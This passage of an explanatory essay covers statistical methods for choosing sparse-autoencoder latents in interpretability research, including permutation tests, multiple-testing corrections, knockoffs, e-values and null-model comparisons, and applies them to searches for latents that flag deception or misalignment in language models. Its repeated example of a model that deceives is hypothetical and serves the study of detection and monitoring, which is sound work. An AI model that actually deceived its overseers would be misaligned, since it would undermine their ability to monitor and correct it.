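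If a researcher mistakenly leaves the original arrangement out of the count, an unrelated latent can get a p-value of zero and pass any correction. With 999 random shuffles, each unrelated latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating all of them, so about 33 of 32,768 unrelated latents would pass. Counting the original prevents this by making the smallest possible p-value 1/1,000, but that is still too large to meet Bonferroni's threshold for 32,768 latents, about 0.0000015. Meeting that threshold requires at least 655,360 arrangements.

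The maxT method needs far fewer shuffles. After each shuffle, the researcher records only the largest standardised difference among all the latents, then accepts the latents whose standardised difference in the unshuffled data exceeds 95% of these maxima. Each shuffle moves a transcript's latents together, so the maxima reflect how much the latents overlap. Hemerik notes that maxT can therefore be more powerful than Bonferroni when the dependence is positive.

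If a researcher gives the same prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning, the test should use the difference within each before-and-after pair. If fine-tuning had no effect on a latent, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the researcher flips the signs at random instead of shuffling labels. Hemerik applies this to six pairs of maize plants from an experiment by Charles Darwin. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, 44 give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p = 0.69. With *n* pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, so the researcher needs at least 21 prompts for any latent to pass a Bonferroni correction across 32,768 latents.

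The most tempting way to get smaller p-values is to count tokens instead of transcripts. A set of 200 transcripts with 500 tokens each contains 100,000 activation values per latent, but the values within a transcript resemble one another because they share a topic, a speaker and a style. If two tokens from the same transcript have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over transcripts of *n* tokens is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

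1 + (n − 1)ρ

Even a ρ of 0.05 gives a factor of about 26 for 500 tokens, so a test that treats the tokens as independent uses a standard error about five times too small. About 70% of unrelated latents would pass p < 0.05, and 35% would pass even Bonferroni's threshold for 32,768 tests. The Bonferroni correction should produce false positives in only 5% of searches, but here it would produce more than 11,000 in a single search.

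To avoid this, the researcher can reduce each transcript to one number per latent, or shuffle the labels of whole transcripts. The same problem arises when a model is sampled several times on each prompt. Sampling 100 replies to each of the 44 prompts in OpenAI's emergent misalignment study would give 4,400 replies but only 44 independent prompts, so a claim about how the model responds to prompts in general would rest on 44 observations. Excerpts from one document should also stay together in a shuffle. Some methods avoid p-values, including the "knockoffs" that Enkhbayar applied to SAE latents.

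### Testing every concept in an SAE

Carlson's framework for comparing groups of texts shows how correction works in practice. He developed it for economists who analyse written answers from experiments, released it in October 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

For each answer, Carlson records a 1 for every latent that is active on any token and a 0 for every other latent. Each person contributes one row of zeros and ones, so the number of tokens cannot inflate the sample size. After he drops latents that are never active in the dataset, about 5,000 remain. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect on the probability that the latent's concept appears.

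The framework controls the k-FWER, which is the probability of accepting *k* or more false candidates. With k = 1 this is the ordinary FWER. With k = 5 and α = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance of five or more false positives. Carlson simulates chance results by multiplying each person's deviations from the average by a random number that is the same for all of that person's latents. Like maxT, this preserves the dependence between latents. He records the k-th largest result of each simulation and uses the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. If at least *k* latents pass, he recalculates the threshold for the rest and repeats.

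A second language model then labels the accepted latents, using the answers on which they are most active. Carlson tests each label on held-out answers by checking whether a model given only the label can predict where the latent is active.

He reanalysed four experiments. The last three columns show how many latents each procedure accepted, where he reports it.

| Experiment | Texts | Latents tested | Bonferroni | k = 1 | k = 5 |
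|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 97 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Seeing a tweet about police funding that cites an article | 879 | 4,697 | – | 5 | 15 |
| Writing an email with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | – | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, the framework recovered the original finding that people who had read about pent-up demand mentioned demand and spending more often. It also found increases in concepts that the original researchers had not coded, such as greed. The original study had reported fewer mentions of an energy crisis, but Carlson found no change in energy concepts and a decrease in concepts about the war in Ukraine and international actors. In the email experiment, ChatGPT increased empathetic language and reduced informal words. Three of the 128 accepted latents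 tracked the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well", so the count of accepted latents overstates the number of separate discoveries.

The guarantee for *k* = 5 is much more useful for a long list than a short one. Four false positives would be 2.5% of the 162 latents in the first experiment but 27% of the 15 in the third. The theory also holds only for large samples and small values of *k*. Carlson suggests checking it by randomly assigning people to fake treatments and counting the latents that pass, all of which must be false positives.

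These experiments used random assignment, so a difference between the groups is evidence of the treatment's effect. Misalignment researchers do not assign deception to transcripts at random, so a difference between deceptive and honest transcripts could still come from a systematic artefact.

### Is correction too conservative for exploration?

A researcher looking for candidates might object that strict correction discards real candidates at a stage when false ones do little harm, because later experiments will remove them. Hemerik remarks that failing to reject a null hypothesis is in a sense not an error, since the researcher makes no claim. But the objection is especially strong in safety work, because a monitor that omits a real warning sign can fail without anyone noticing.

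The objection is correct for the FWER. The table below uses the earlier example of 32,768 latents, of which 328 are truly more active in deceptive transcripts, by half a standard deviation. It assumes independent latents and 100 transcripts of each kind.

| Procedure | Real latents accepted | False latents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, p < 0.05 | 308 | 1,622 |
| BH, FDR 50% | 266 | 261 |
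| BH, FDR 5% | 145 | 8 |
| BY, FDR 5% | 58 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni, FWER 5% | 33 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni misses 90% of the real latents. Holm hardly helps, because accepting 33 latents out of 32,768 raises its threshold by only 0.1%. Carlson's first experiment suggests that the choice of error rate matters more than the choice of method. Replacing Bonferroni with a procedure that accounts for dependence added nine latents, and then allowing up to four false positives added another 56.

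An exploratory researcher can keep the correction and accept a higher error rate. BH at an FDR of 50% still finds 266 of the 328 real latents, and about half of its list is real. Dropping the correction adds another 42 real latents but also 1,361 more false ones, so each extra discovery requires about 33 follow-up experiments. That could be worthwhile if the next test is quick and automatic, but not if it means hours of steering and reading transcripts. How to set the FDR level based on this effort is a question for the inclusion rules.

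With only 20 transcripts of each kind, BH at 5% would usually accept nothing, and at 50% it would accept only about seven latents, half of them false. Uncorrected testing would find more, but 93% of them would be false, as calculated earlier. The researcher would therefore learn more by collecting more transcripts.

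## Knockoffs and e-values applied to SAE latents

Researchers can also control the false discovery rate without p-values, and two studies have tried this on SAE latents. Enkhbayar used Model-X knockoffs, which give each latent a synthetic counterpart and use these counterparts to estimate how many false positives to expect. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, listed for ICML 2026, uses e-values, which measure evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

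### How knockoffs work

The tests described so far compare one latent at a time with a label, so they accept latents that correlate with the label only through some other latent. If the "deception" latent tracks deception and a "courtroom" latent often activates on the same passages, both will pass. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) uses a stricter definition, under which a latent X_j is null if it adds no information about the label Y once the values of all the other latents are known.

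Logistic regression p-values are badly wrong when the model has many variables, so putting all the latents into one regression and checking each coefficient's p-value is not a reliable test of this. When Candès and colleagues simulated 500 observations of 200 variables, an irrelevant variable got a p-value below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3% of runs, which is 15 to 23 times the expected rate of 0.1%.

Knockoffs avoid the problem by supplying a control for each latent. The researcher generates a twin X̃_j for every X_j so that two conditions hold:

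- Swapping any set of latents with their twins leaves the joint distribution of all latents and twins unchanged.
- The twins contain no information about the label beyond what the latents contain. This holds automatically if the researcher generates them without looking at the labels.

A shuffled copy of the latent would not work as its knockoff, because shuffling breaks the latent's correlations with the other latents as well as with the label. The "courtroom" latent correlates with deception because of the "deception" latent, so a fair control for it must be just as strongly correlated with the "deception" latent.

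If the latents follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix Σ, there is a simple recipe. For latents centred at zero,

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise,  where the noise has covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

Here S is a diagonal matrix that the researcher chooses. The twins have the same covariances with one another as the latents do. A latent with variance 1 has a correlation of 1 − s_j with its twin, where s_j is the latent's entry in S. A larger s_j makes the twin easier to tell from the original, which increases the power of the test.

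The researcher next fits a single model to the latents and twins together. With b_j as the coefficient of a latent and b̃_j as that of its twin, the test statistic is

W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|

A relevant latent should score higher than its knockoff and get a large positive W. A null latent and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its magnitude.

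This symmetry provides the estimate of false positives. About as many null latents will have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t, and the researcher can count everything below −t. The knockoff+ rule takes the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + #{W_j ≤ −t}) / #{W_j ≥ t} ≤ q

where # means "the number of" and q is the target FDR. If 40 latents have a W of at least 0.2 and three have a W of −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 4/40, so all 40 pass at q = 0.1. Candès and colleagues prove that the FDR is then at most q for any sample size and any relation between latents and label. The proof requires twins that satisfy the swap condition exactly.

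### 129 latents for the sentiment of film reviews

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative, through Pythia-70M and recorded the SAE latents at layer 3. He kept the 512 of the 32,768 latents with the highest average activation, because estimating the covariance matrix directly requires more sentences than latents. He then generated a Gaussian knockoff of each latent, fitted a penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 variables, and applied knockoff+ at q = 0.1. This gave a threshold of 0.158, which 129 latents passed.

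Those two figures imply that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower, since the number of such latents, N, must satisfy (1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1. The contrast between 129 latents on the positive side and at most 11 on the negative side is the main evidence in the study, and the signs of all the W values agree with it. Of the 512 values, 332 were positive. If every latent were null, about 256 would be positive, with a standard deviation of 11. If the twins were adequate, some of these latents almost certainly contain information about sentiment.

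Enkhbayar goes further, describing the 129 as genuine features and the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. He also says that the method controls the FDR regardless of the underlying distribution.

### A Gaussian stand-in for sparse latents

The claim about distributions holds for the relation between latents and label, which can take any form, but not for the latents themselves. The guarantee requires the latents' actual joint distribution, which Enkhbayar replaced with a Gaussian that has the estimated covariances.

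An SAE latent is exactly zero on many inputs and never negative. One of the 129 is active on only 5% of inputs. A latent's Gaussian knockoff is a weighted sum of latents plus continuous noise, so it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The two are easy to tell apart, so the swap condition fails. Selecting highly active latents makes the mismatch milder than it would be across the whole SAE, since seven of the ten latents with the highest W are active on more than half of the inputs.

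*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) shows that the possible inflation of the FDR grows with the error in the estimated distribution of each variable given the others. It cites examples from *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) in which knockoffs that matched only the means and covariances of heavy-tailed variables failed to control the FDR.

Some evidence also favours the Gaussian shortcut. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that Gaussian twins control the FDR for non-Gaussian variables as the sample grows, if W comes from certain statistics based on correlations or regression coefficients. This works because those statistics depend only on means and covariances, which the twins reproduce. In the paper's test on HIV mutations, which are categorical and far from Gaussian, the FDR stayed near or below the 20% target in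 almost every case. *ARK* (2023) found it slightly above the same target in a few simulations where the researchers estimated the distribution from the data they were testing.

Enkhbayar also computes W from regression coefficients, but the regression is logistic, so its coefficients depend on more than means and covariances. Fan and colleagues conjecture that such statistics need knockoffs that match the higher moments too. So although the real FDR among the 129 latents may be close to 10%, no theorem in these papers guarantees it.

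A simulation could settle much of this. *Deep Knockoffs* describes a check that keeps the real variables but uses invented labels. An SAE researcher could pick 30 latents at random, generate labels that depend only on those 30, run the knockoff procedure, and calculate the fraction of accepted latents that are not among the 30. Averaging this fraction over many repetitions estimates the FDR for these latents and knockoffs, without further runs of the language model. Enkhbayar does not report running this check.

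Better knockoffs are also possible. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) builds knockoffs for counts of gut bacteria, many of which are zero, from distributions with extra probability at zero. Latents are not counts, but a similar design could combine a spike at zero with a continuous distribution for the positive values. The researcher can also estimate the distribution from unlabelled text, as Barber and colleagues suggest for genetics, where unlabelled samples are plentiful. In a search for misalignment, that text would have to resemble the labelled transcripts, because latents may be distributed differently on ordinary web pages than on a set in which half of the transcripts are deceptive.

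### What the W values do not show

Half of all null latents should have a negative W, and the knockoff+ rule relies on this to estimate the number of false positives. Chance also produces a few large negative values among 512 latents. Enkhbayar lists the five latents with the most negative W, the lowest at −0.445, calls such latents actively misleading, and suggests that they capture spurious relationships. Their negative values are no evidence that these five latents are special.

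Latents that fail the threshold can still be relevant, and Enkhbayar's figures suggest that the filter missed some. Null latents produce as many positive values as negative ones on average, so the surplus of positive values must come from relevant latents. There were 332 positive values and at most 180 negative ones, a surplus of at least 152, with a standard error of about 19. If 12 of the 129 accepted latents are false discoveries, 117 are relevant, which leaves about 35 relevant latents that did not pass. This estimate makes the same assumption about the twins as the rest of the study.

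The way the twins were built probably reduced power too. Enkhbayar gave every latent the same s, which cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Candès and colleagues warn that this eigenvalue tends to be extremely small with many variables, which makes each variable nearly indistinguishable from its twin. Redundancy can also cause misses. If two latents are near-copies, neither adds much to the other, so both can be missed even though they track sentiment.

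The study also reports two measures of the separation between selected and rejected latents. Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations, is 1.79, and the average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rejected ones. These figures are circular because the study selects latents by their W. Normally distributed random numbers, split at the top quarter, give a Cohen's d of about 2.7. They give a ratio of only about 2, but the ratio depends on the shape of the distribution and is weak evidence that the selected latents are real.

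Enkhbayar reports 77.4% accuracy on the sentences used to fit the classifier. In one place he attributes this to the selected latents alone, and in another to all 512 latents and their knockoffs. The difference matters because a classifier with more inputs can fit more labels by chance. A least-squares classifier would reproduce about 72% of 4,096 random labels from 1,024 columns of random numbers, but about 57% from 129 columns. A penalty on the coefficients would lower both figures. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided the problem.

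Finally, the twins are random, and he used a single seed. Another seed would give different twins and W values, and so a somewhat different list. The share of false positives in any one list can also be well above the 10% target.

### E-values and stopping early

Knockoffs need labels but no experiments on the model. Ablation tests need at least one extra run of the model for every candidate and prompt, so researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But ordinary p-values are not valid when the decision to stop depends on the results so far. A researcher who plans 1,000 prompts, computes a p-value after every 100 and stops at the first one below 0.05 has about a 19% chance of accepting an unrelated latent.

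An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of reaching 20 units is at most 1/20, because the expected capital is at most 1 and the capital can't be negative. An e-value of 20 is therefore at least as strong evidence as a p-value of 0.05, and the reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value.

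An e-process is the record of this capital over time. Suppose the null hypothesis is that ablating a latent lowers a model's score on at most half of all prompts. The gambler stakes 40% of the capital on each prompt, which multiplies the capital by 1.4 if the score falls and by 0.6 otherwise. If the score falls on 12 of 20 prompts, the capital ends at 0.95, so there is no evidence against the null hypothesis. If it falls on 18, the capital ends at 154.

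Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The researcher can therefore safely check the capital after every prompt, stop when it reaches 1/α, or add more prompts when the result is unclear. The size of each bet can depend on earlier results, but the researcher has to fix it before seeing the next result.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same idea to put confidence limits on the average effect of an intervention, scored from 0 to 1. A simple method needs 738 trials to estimate this average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence if the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance. The simplest version that lets the researcher monitor results continuously and stop at any time needs about 4,200. Betting avoids most of this increase when the results vary little. In the paper's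 experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small, it reduced the number of trials needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

E-values are also easy to combine. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, note that a researcher can multiply e-values from successive experiments if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results, and can average them even without this condition. If a latent had e-values of 4, 3 and 5 on three separately trained model organisms, the product would be 60, which would be convincing for a latent chosen in advance but not for the best of 32,768.

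### The e-BH rule

To accept candidates from a large pool, Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The e-BH rule sorts the e-values of K candidates from the largest down, finds the largest k for which

e₍ₖ₎ ≥ K/(αk)

and accepts the k candidates with the largest e-values. This is the same as running BH on 1/e, but it controls the FDR under any dependence between candidates, with no correction like that of Benjamini-Yekutieli.

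*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the short proof. If k of the K candidates are accepted, each accepted candidate has an e-value of at least K/(αk), so its share of the list, 1/k, is at most α/K times its e-value. The false share of the list is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all null candidates. Each null candidate's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K null candidates, so the expected false share is at most α. Expected values add up whether or not the candidates are independent, so the bound holds even when latents overlap.

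The e-BH procedure controls the FDR under any dependence, but *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes it as conservative in practice, with an FDR often far below the target and a corresponding loss of power. The loss is especially large when the e-values are converted from p-values. With one valid conversion, e = 1/√p − 1, a sixth acceptance among 89 candidates at α = 0.05 would require a p-value of about 0.00001, whereas BH would accept 0.0034. E-values are more useful when the researcher can construct them directly, as with a sequence of ablations.

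E-values also offer a remedy for the reliance on a single seed in Enkhbayar's study. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), every procedure that controls the FDR is a form of e-BH. For knockoff+, each accepted latent gets the value m/(1 + N), where m is the number of latents tested and N is the number at or below the negative threshold. Every other latent gets zero. In Enkhbayar's run, the accepted latents would get at least 512/12, or 42.7, and e-BH requires a value of at least 39.7 for each latent to accept 129 of them at an FDR target of 0.1. A researcher could average these values over 50 sets of knockoff twins and apply e-BH once, which would favour latents that pass consistently. However, each run would need a stricter target than the final list. If only 100 latents passed every time with a value of 42.7 and no others ever passed, e-BH would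 require 51.2 and accept none.

### Six latents in GPT-2 small

Khera combined e-processes and e-BH to test whether latents from publicly available SAEs for GPT-2 small are causally necessary for indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Khera built an e-process for each of 89 candidate latents from paired ablations, and the procedure accepted six at α = 0.05. Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit accepted none on the same data.

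For e-BH to accept six of 89 candidates, each of the six needs an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Because e-values multiply as evidence accumulates, 17 successes in a row would be enough in the betting example above. The seventh-best candidate must have had an e-value below about 254, since e-BH would otherwise have accepted seven.

The knockoffs may have failed for purely arithmetical reasons. The numerator in the knockoff+ rule is never less than 1, so at q = 0.05 the list must either be empty or contain at least 20 latents. If only six of the 89 candidates were relevant, knockoff+ could return a list only if at least 14 null latents all got a positive W and ranked above every latent with a negative W. The probability of that is at most 1 in 16,384, so even perfect knockoffs would almost certainly have produced an empty list.

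This explains the contrast if Khera used knockoff+ at the same 5% level and fewer than about 20 candidates added predictive information. It does not explain the contrast if Khera used the original knockoff rule, which omits the 1 from the numerator and can return a short list. Either way, the contrast does not show that e-values are more sensitive. A fairer comparison would run both methods at the 20% level, where knockoff+ has a minimum list size of five. The conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues is another option. It redraws one latent many times from its distribution given the others and computes a p-value. It has no minimum list size, but for BH to select six of 89 candidates at the 5% level, each candidate would need at least 296 redraws, or about 26,000 regressions in total.

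As further support for the method, Khera reports that it made no false discoveries in ten runs on a synthetic task with known answers, at a target of 5%. This fits e-BH's reputation for being conservative, although ten clean runs are compatible with false positives in up to 26% of runs. Khera also reports that five of the six accepted latents have published interpretations that match the structure of the task, but this would be unremarkable if most of the other 83 candidates did too.

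### Predictive information and causal necessity

The two methods also test different null hypotheses, so they could disagree about a latent without either being wrong. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about a label, given the other latents, while Khera tests whether the model's performance on the task depends on the latent. In Enkhbayar's study the label was the sentence's sentiment, not the model's output, so a latent can pass by helping to predict whether a review is positive, even if Pythia-70M never uses it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that his method does not establish causal importance, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the 129 latents as genuine computational patterns.

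The "deception" latent would pass the knockoff test and fail the ablation test if it adds information that no other latent contains, but later layers ignore it. The reverse could happen with a latent that is active on every prompt and helps the model write grammatical sentences.

Both tests can miss redundant latents. If two near-copies both drive deceptive answers, neither adds predictive information given the other, and ablating one may change little because the other still drives those answers. Researchers can reduce this risk by grouping latents that activate on the same passages and testing each group as a unit. Accepting a group supports a claim about the whole group but doesn't show which of its latents matter.

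## Comparison with null models

A latent can match a label far more closely than expected by chance and still not be evidence of a relevant mechanism, because the method might give the same result on a system without one. If a network with random weights also contains a latent that separates deceptive from honest transcripts, finding one in a trained model doesn't show that the model has learned a concept of deception. Multiple-testing corrections don't address this problem because they only account for chance associations in the data. The researcher has to run the same analysis on a null model, a system built to lack the effect, and compare the results.

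### The dead salmon

The best-known null model is the dead salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird et al., 2009). Bennett and colleagues put the salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photograph and rest periods. At p < 0.001 without correction, 16 voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, and sometimes many more because smoothed voxels tend to pass in groups. When Bennett and colleagues controlled the FDR or the FWER, no voxel passed, even at an error rate of 25%.

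The study is therefore an argument for correction, which many researchers were skipping. In a longer 2010 article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had used correction, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, note that people often cite the dead salmon study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. They blame the study's only figure, which shows the result before correction for multiple comparisons. Because the original data are lost, they scanned another dead salmon. They again found clusters that disappeared after correction, although one would have survived if it had been slightly larger.

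The salmon's signal contained only noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons was enough. A neural network with random weights is a harder case because its activations do depend on the input.

### Probes on random networks

The counterpart in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the randomly initialised BERT described earlier. Before correction, several of its components correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. A probe trained on its activations also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

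One likely reason is that random weights scramble the input without erasing it. A word gets roughly the same arbitrary vector whenever it occurs, so sentences with "wonderful" have different average activations from sentences with "awful", and a probe can learn the difference even if the network does not represent sentiment.

The paper therefore recommends random networks instead of guessing as the baseline. The researcher reinitialises the network B times, repeats the analysis on each copy and calculates

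p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

As in a permutation test, B limits how small p can be, so a result below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks.

One study compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 random networks, using 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and the effect was much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag.

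A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The last layers of the trained model beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but the paper calls the trained layers' improvement slight. The standard deviation here measures the spread among random networks, so that spread must have been small.

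Despite the sentiment result, BERT may still add something to the words it receives, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, so even a layer that beat all of them would miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042 for BERT's 12 layers.

### SAEs on random transformers

SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model labeled 100 latents from each SAE based on the texts that activated each latent most. To score each label, the language model used it to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent.

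The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so that a word had a different vector each time it occurred. The scores then fell to about chance. The scores therefore measure something, but a latent can score well just by responding consistently to a particular word.

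Most latents in the random networks seem to have responded to only a few different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels.

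The labels could hide this difference. One latent at layer 20 of a random network was labeled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". In its top three examples, it activated only on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A researcher searching the labels for signs of power-seeking could easily have shortlisted it.

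Other experiments have separated trained from random networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that Bricken and colleagues separated them using label scores for one-layer transformers in 2023, and that Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a contributor summarises replies from several interpretability researchers, who accept Heap and colleagues' results but attribute them partly to the labelling procedure. This fits the finding about single tokens, which are easy to label. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs find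 nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Random directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they froze the encoder at random values, which fixes the direction that activates each latent. In another they froze the decoder, which fixes the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. A milder version let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. Most experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents.

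| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact while preserving others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

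The rows come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. For reconstruction and editing facts, only the mild version does, and it is not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent that starts out unrelated to a concept can still move a long way towards it.

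The third row is the most worrying for anyone selecting features. To predict a concept such as the sentiment of a text, the researchers used the latent whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. The best latent with a random decoder did as well as the best trained one, and the best with a random encoder did only slightly worse. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Such a match comes from the latent's direction rather than from the particular texts sampled. If a random direction happens to separate deceptive from honest transcripts because they use different words, it will also separate new transcripts of the same kind, so neither correcting for multiple comparisons nor testing on held-out data would rule it out.

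### What a random network inherits from its input

It does not follow that a feature is worthless because a random network has it too. The input has structure of its own, and a random network can preserve it. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which sparse features *z* produce activations x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

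Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same features are still present, but their directions are now given by WD, so an SAE may find them again. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks make some data look sparser than it was. A "Stark" latent that an SAE finds in a random network therefore reflects a real property of the text, although the network did not learn it through training.

A latent can be useful as a correlate or warning signal even if it isn't a product of training. If transcripts in which a model takes bribes contain the word "bribe", a latent for that word will help a monitor find them, though a text search would also help and use much less compute. A match with a null model is a bigger problem for the claim that a latent represents a concept. If a random network separates honest from deceptive transcripts equally well, the separation is no evidence that the trained model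 represents deception.

The comparison should measure how much the trained model adds. For place names, the embeddings already contained most of the information, but comparing the trained model with guessing would have credited all of it to the later layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests adding a task that a linear probe on the tokens alone cannot solve. For deception, the same sentence could be a lie in one context and true in another. A latent that only tracks the words of the sentence could not separate the two cases.

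Beating a random network is also an easy test to pass, because a trained model differs from a random one in everything it has learned, including grammar, geography and securities law. A latent for stock trading would probably pass, but it would not indicate whether the model is misaligned.

### Choosing a null model

A researcher therefore needs a null model that lacks the property in question and keeps as much as possible of everything else.

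| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it supports | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The model, its latents and the transcripts | The latent is associated with the label | Topic or wording differs between the groups |
| Random directions | The model and the transcripts | This direction works better than an arbitrary one | Most learned directions would also work |
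| Random latents from the same SAE | The model, the SAE and the transcripts | The selection did better than a blind draw | The selected latents track something that accompanies deception |
| Reinitialised weights | The architecture and the transcripts | Training produced the signal | Training on almost any text would produce it |
| A benign model with equal fine-tuning | The original model and the amount of fine-tuning | The change is specific to the harmful training | The datasets or training runs differ in other ways |

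Shuffled labels give the permutation p-values described earlier. Null models built from random directions or random latents involve more choices. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their random directions uniformly and others from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. Matching the covariance usually makes the test harder, because it favours directions in which the activations vary. Random latents should be about as active as the candidate, since ablating a latent that is active on every prompt will usually have more effect than ablating one that is almost always zero. Researchers have also used random latents as a baseline in studies of emergent misalignment.

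For misalignment, the most informative comparison is with a model fine-tuned on benign data, because fine-tuning changes many latents whatever the data. If the "deception" latent's activation rises as much after training on good medical advice as after training on bad advice, the rise is not evidence of misalignment. The comparison needs several benign models, as well as several misaligned ones.

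Every null model also has to go through the same search as the real one. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 latents on the same transcripts, picks the highest-scoring one and compares it with 20 random latents from the SAE. If none of the 1,020 is related to deception, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chosen latent has a 1,000/1,020, or 98%, chance of beating all 20. A fair comparison would use the best of 1,000 random latents.

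A latent in a trained model's SAE has no counterpart in the SAE of a randomly reinitialised network, so the researcher has to compare the best scores from the two SAEs. This can take a lot of compute, because each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours on one GPU, and training SAEs for 20 random networks of that size would take about ten days. Shuffling labels needs no further runs of the model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options that take little compute, such as rotating the activations at random or reinitialising only part of the network.

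### Four failure modes

Besides estimation error, which includes the chance false positives discussed in earlier sections, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes three ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly. If a model represents lying and concealment separately, no single "deception" latent will track both well.
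- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between quantity and claim means that the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about.

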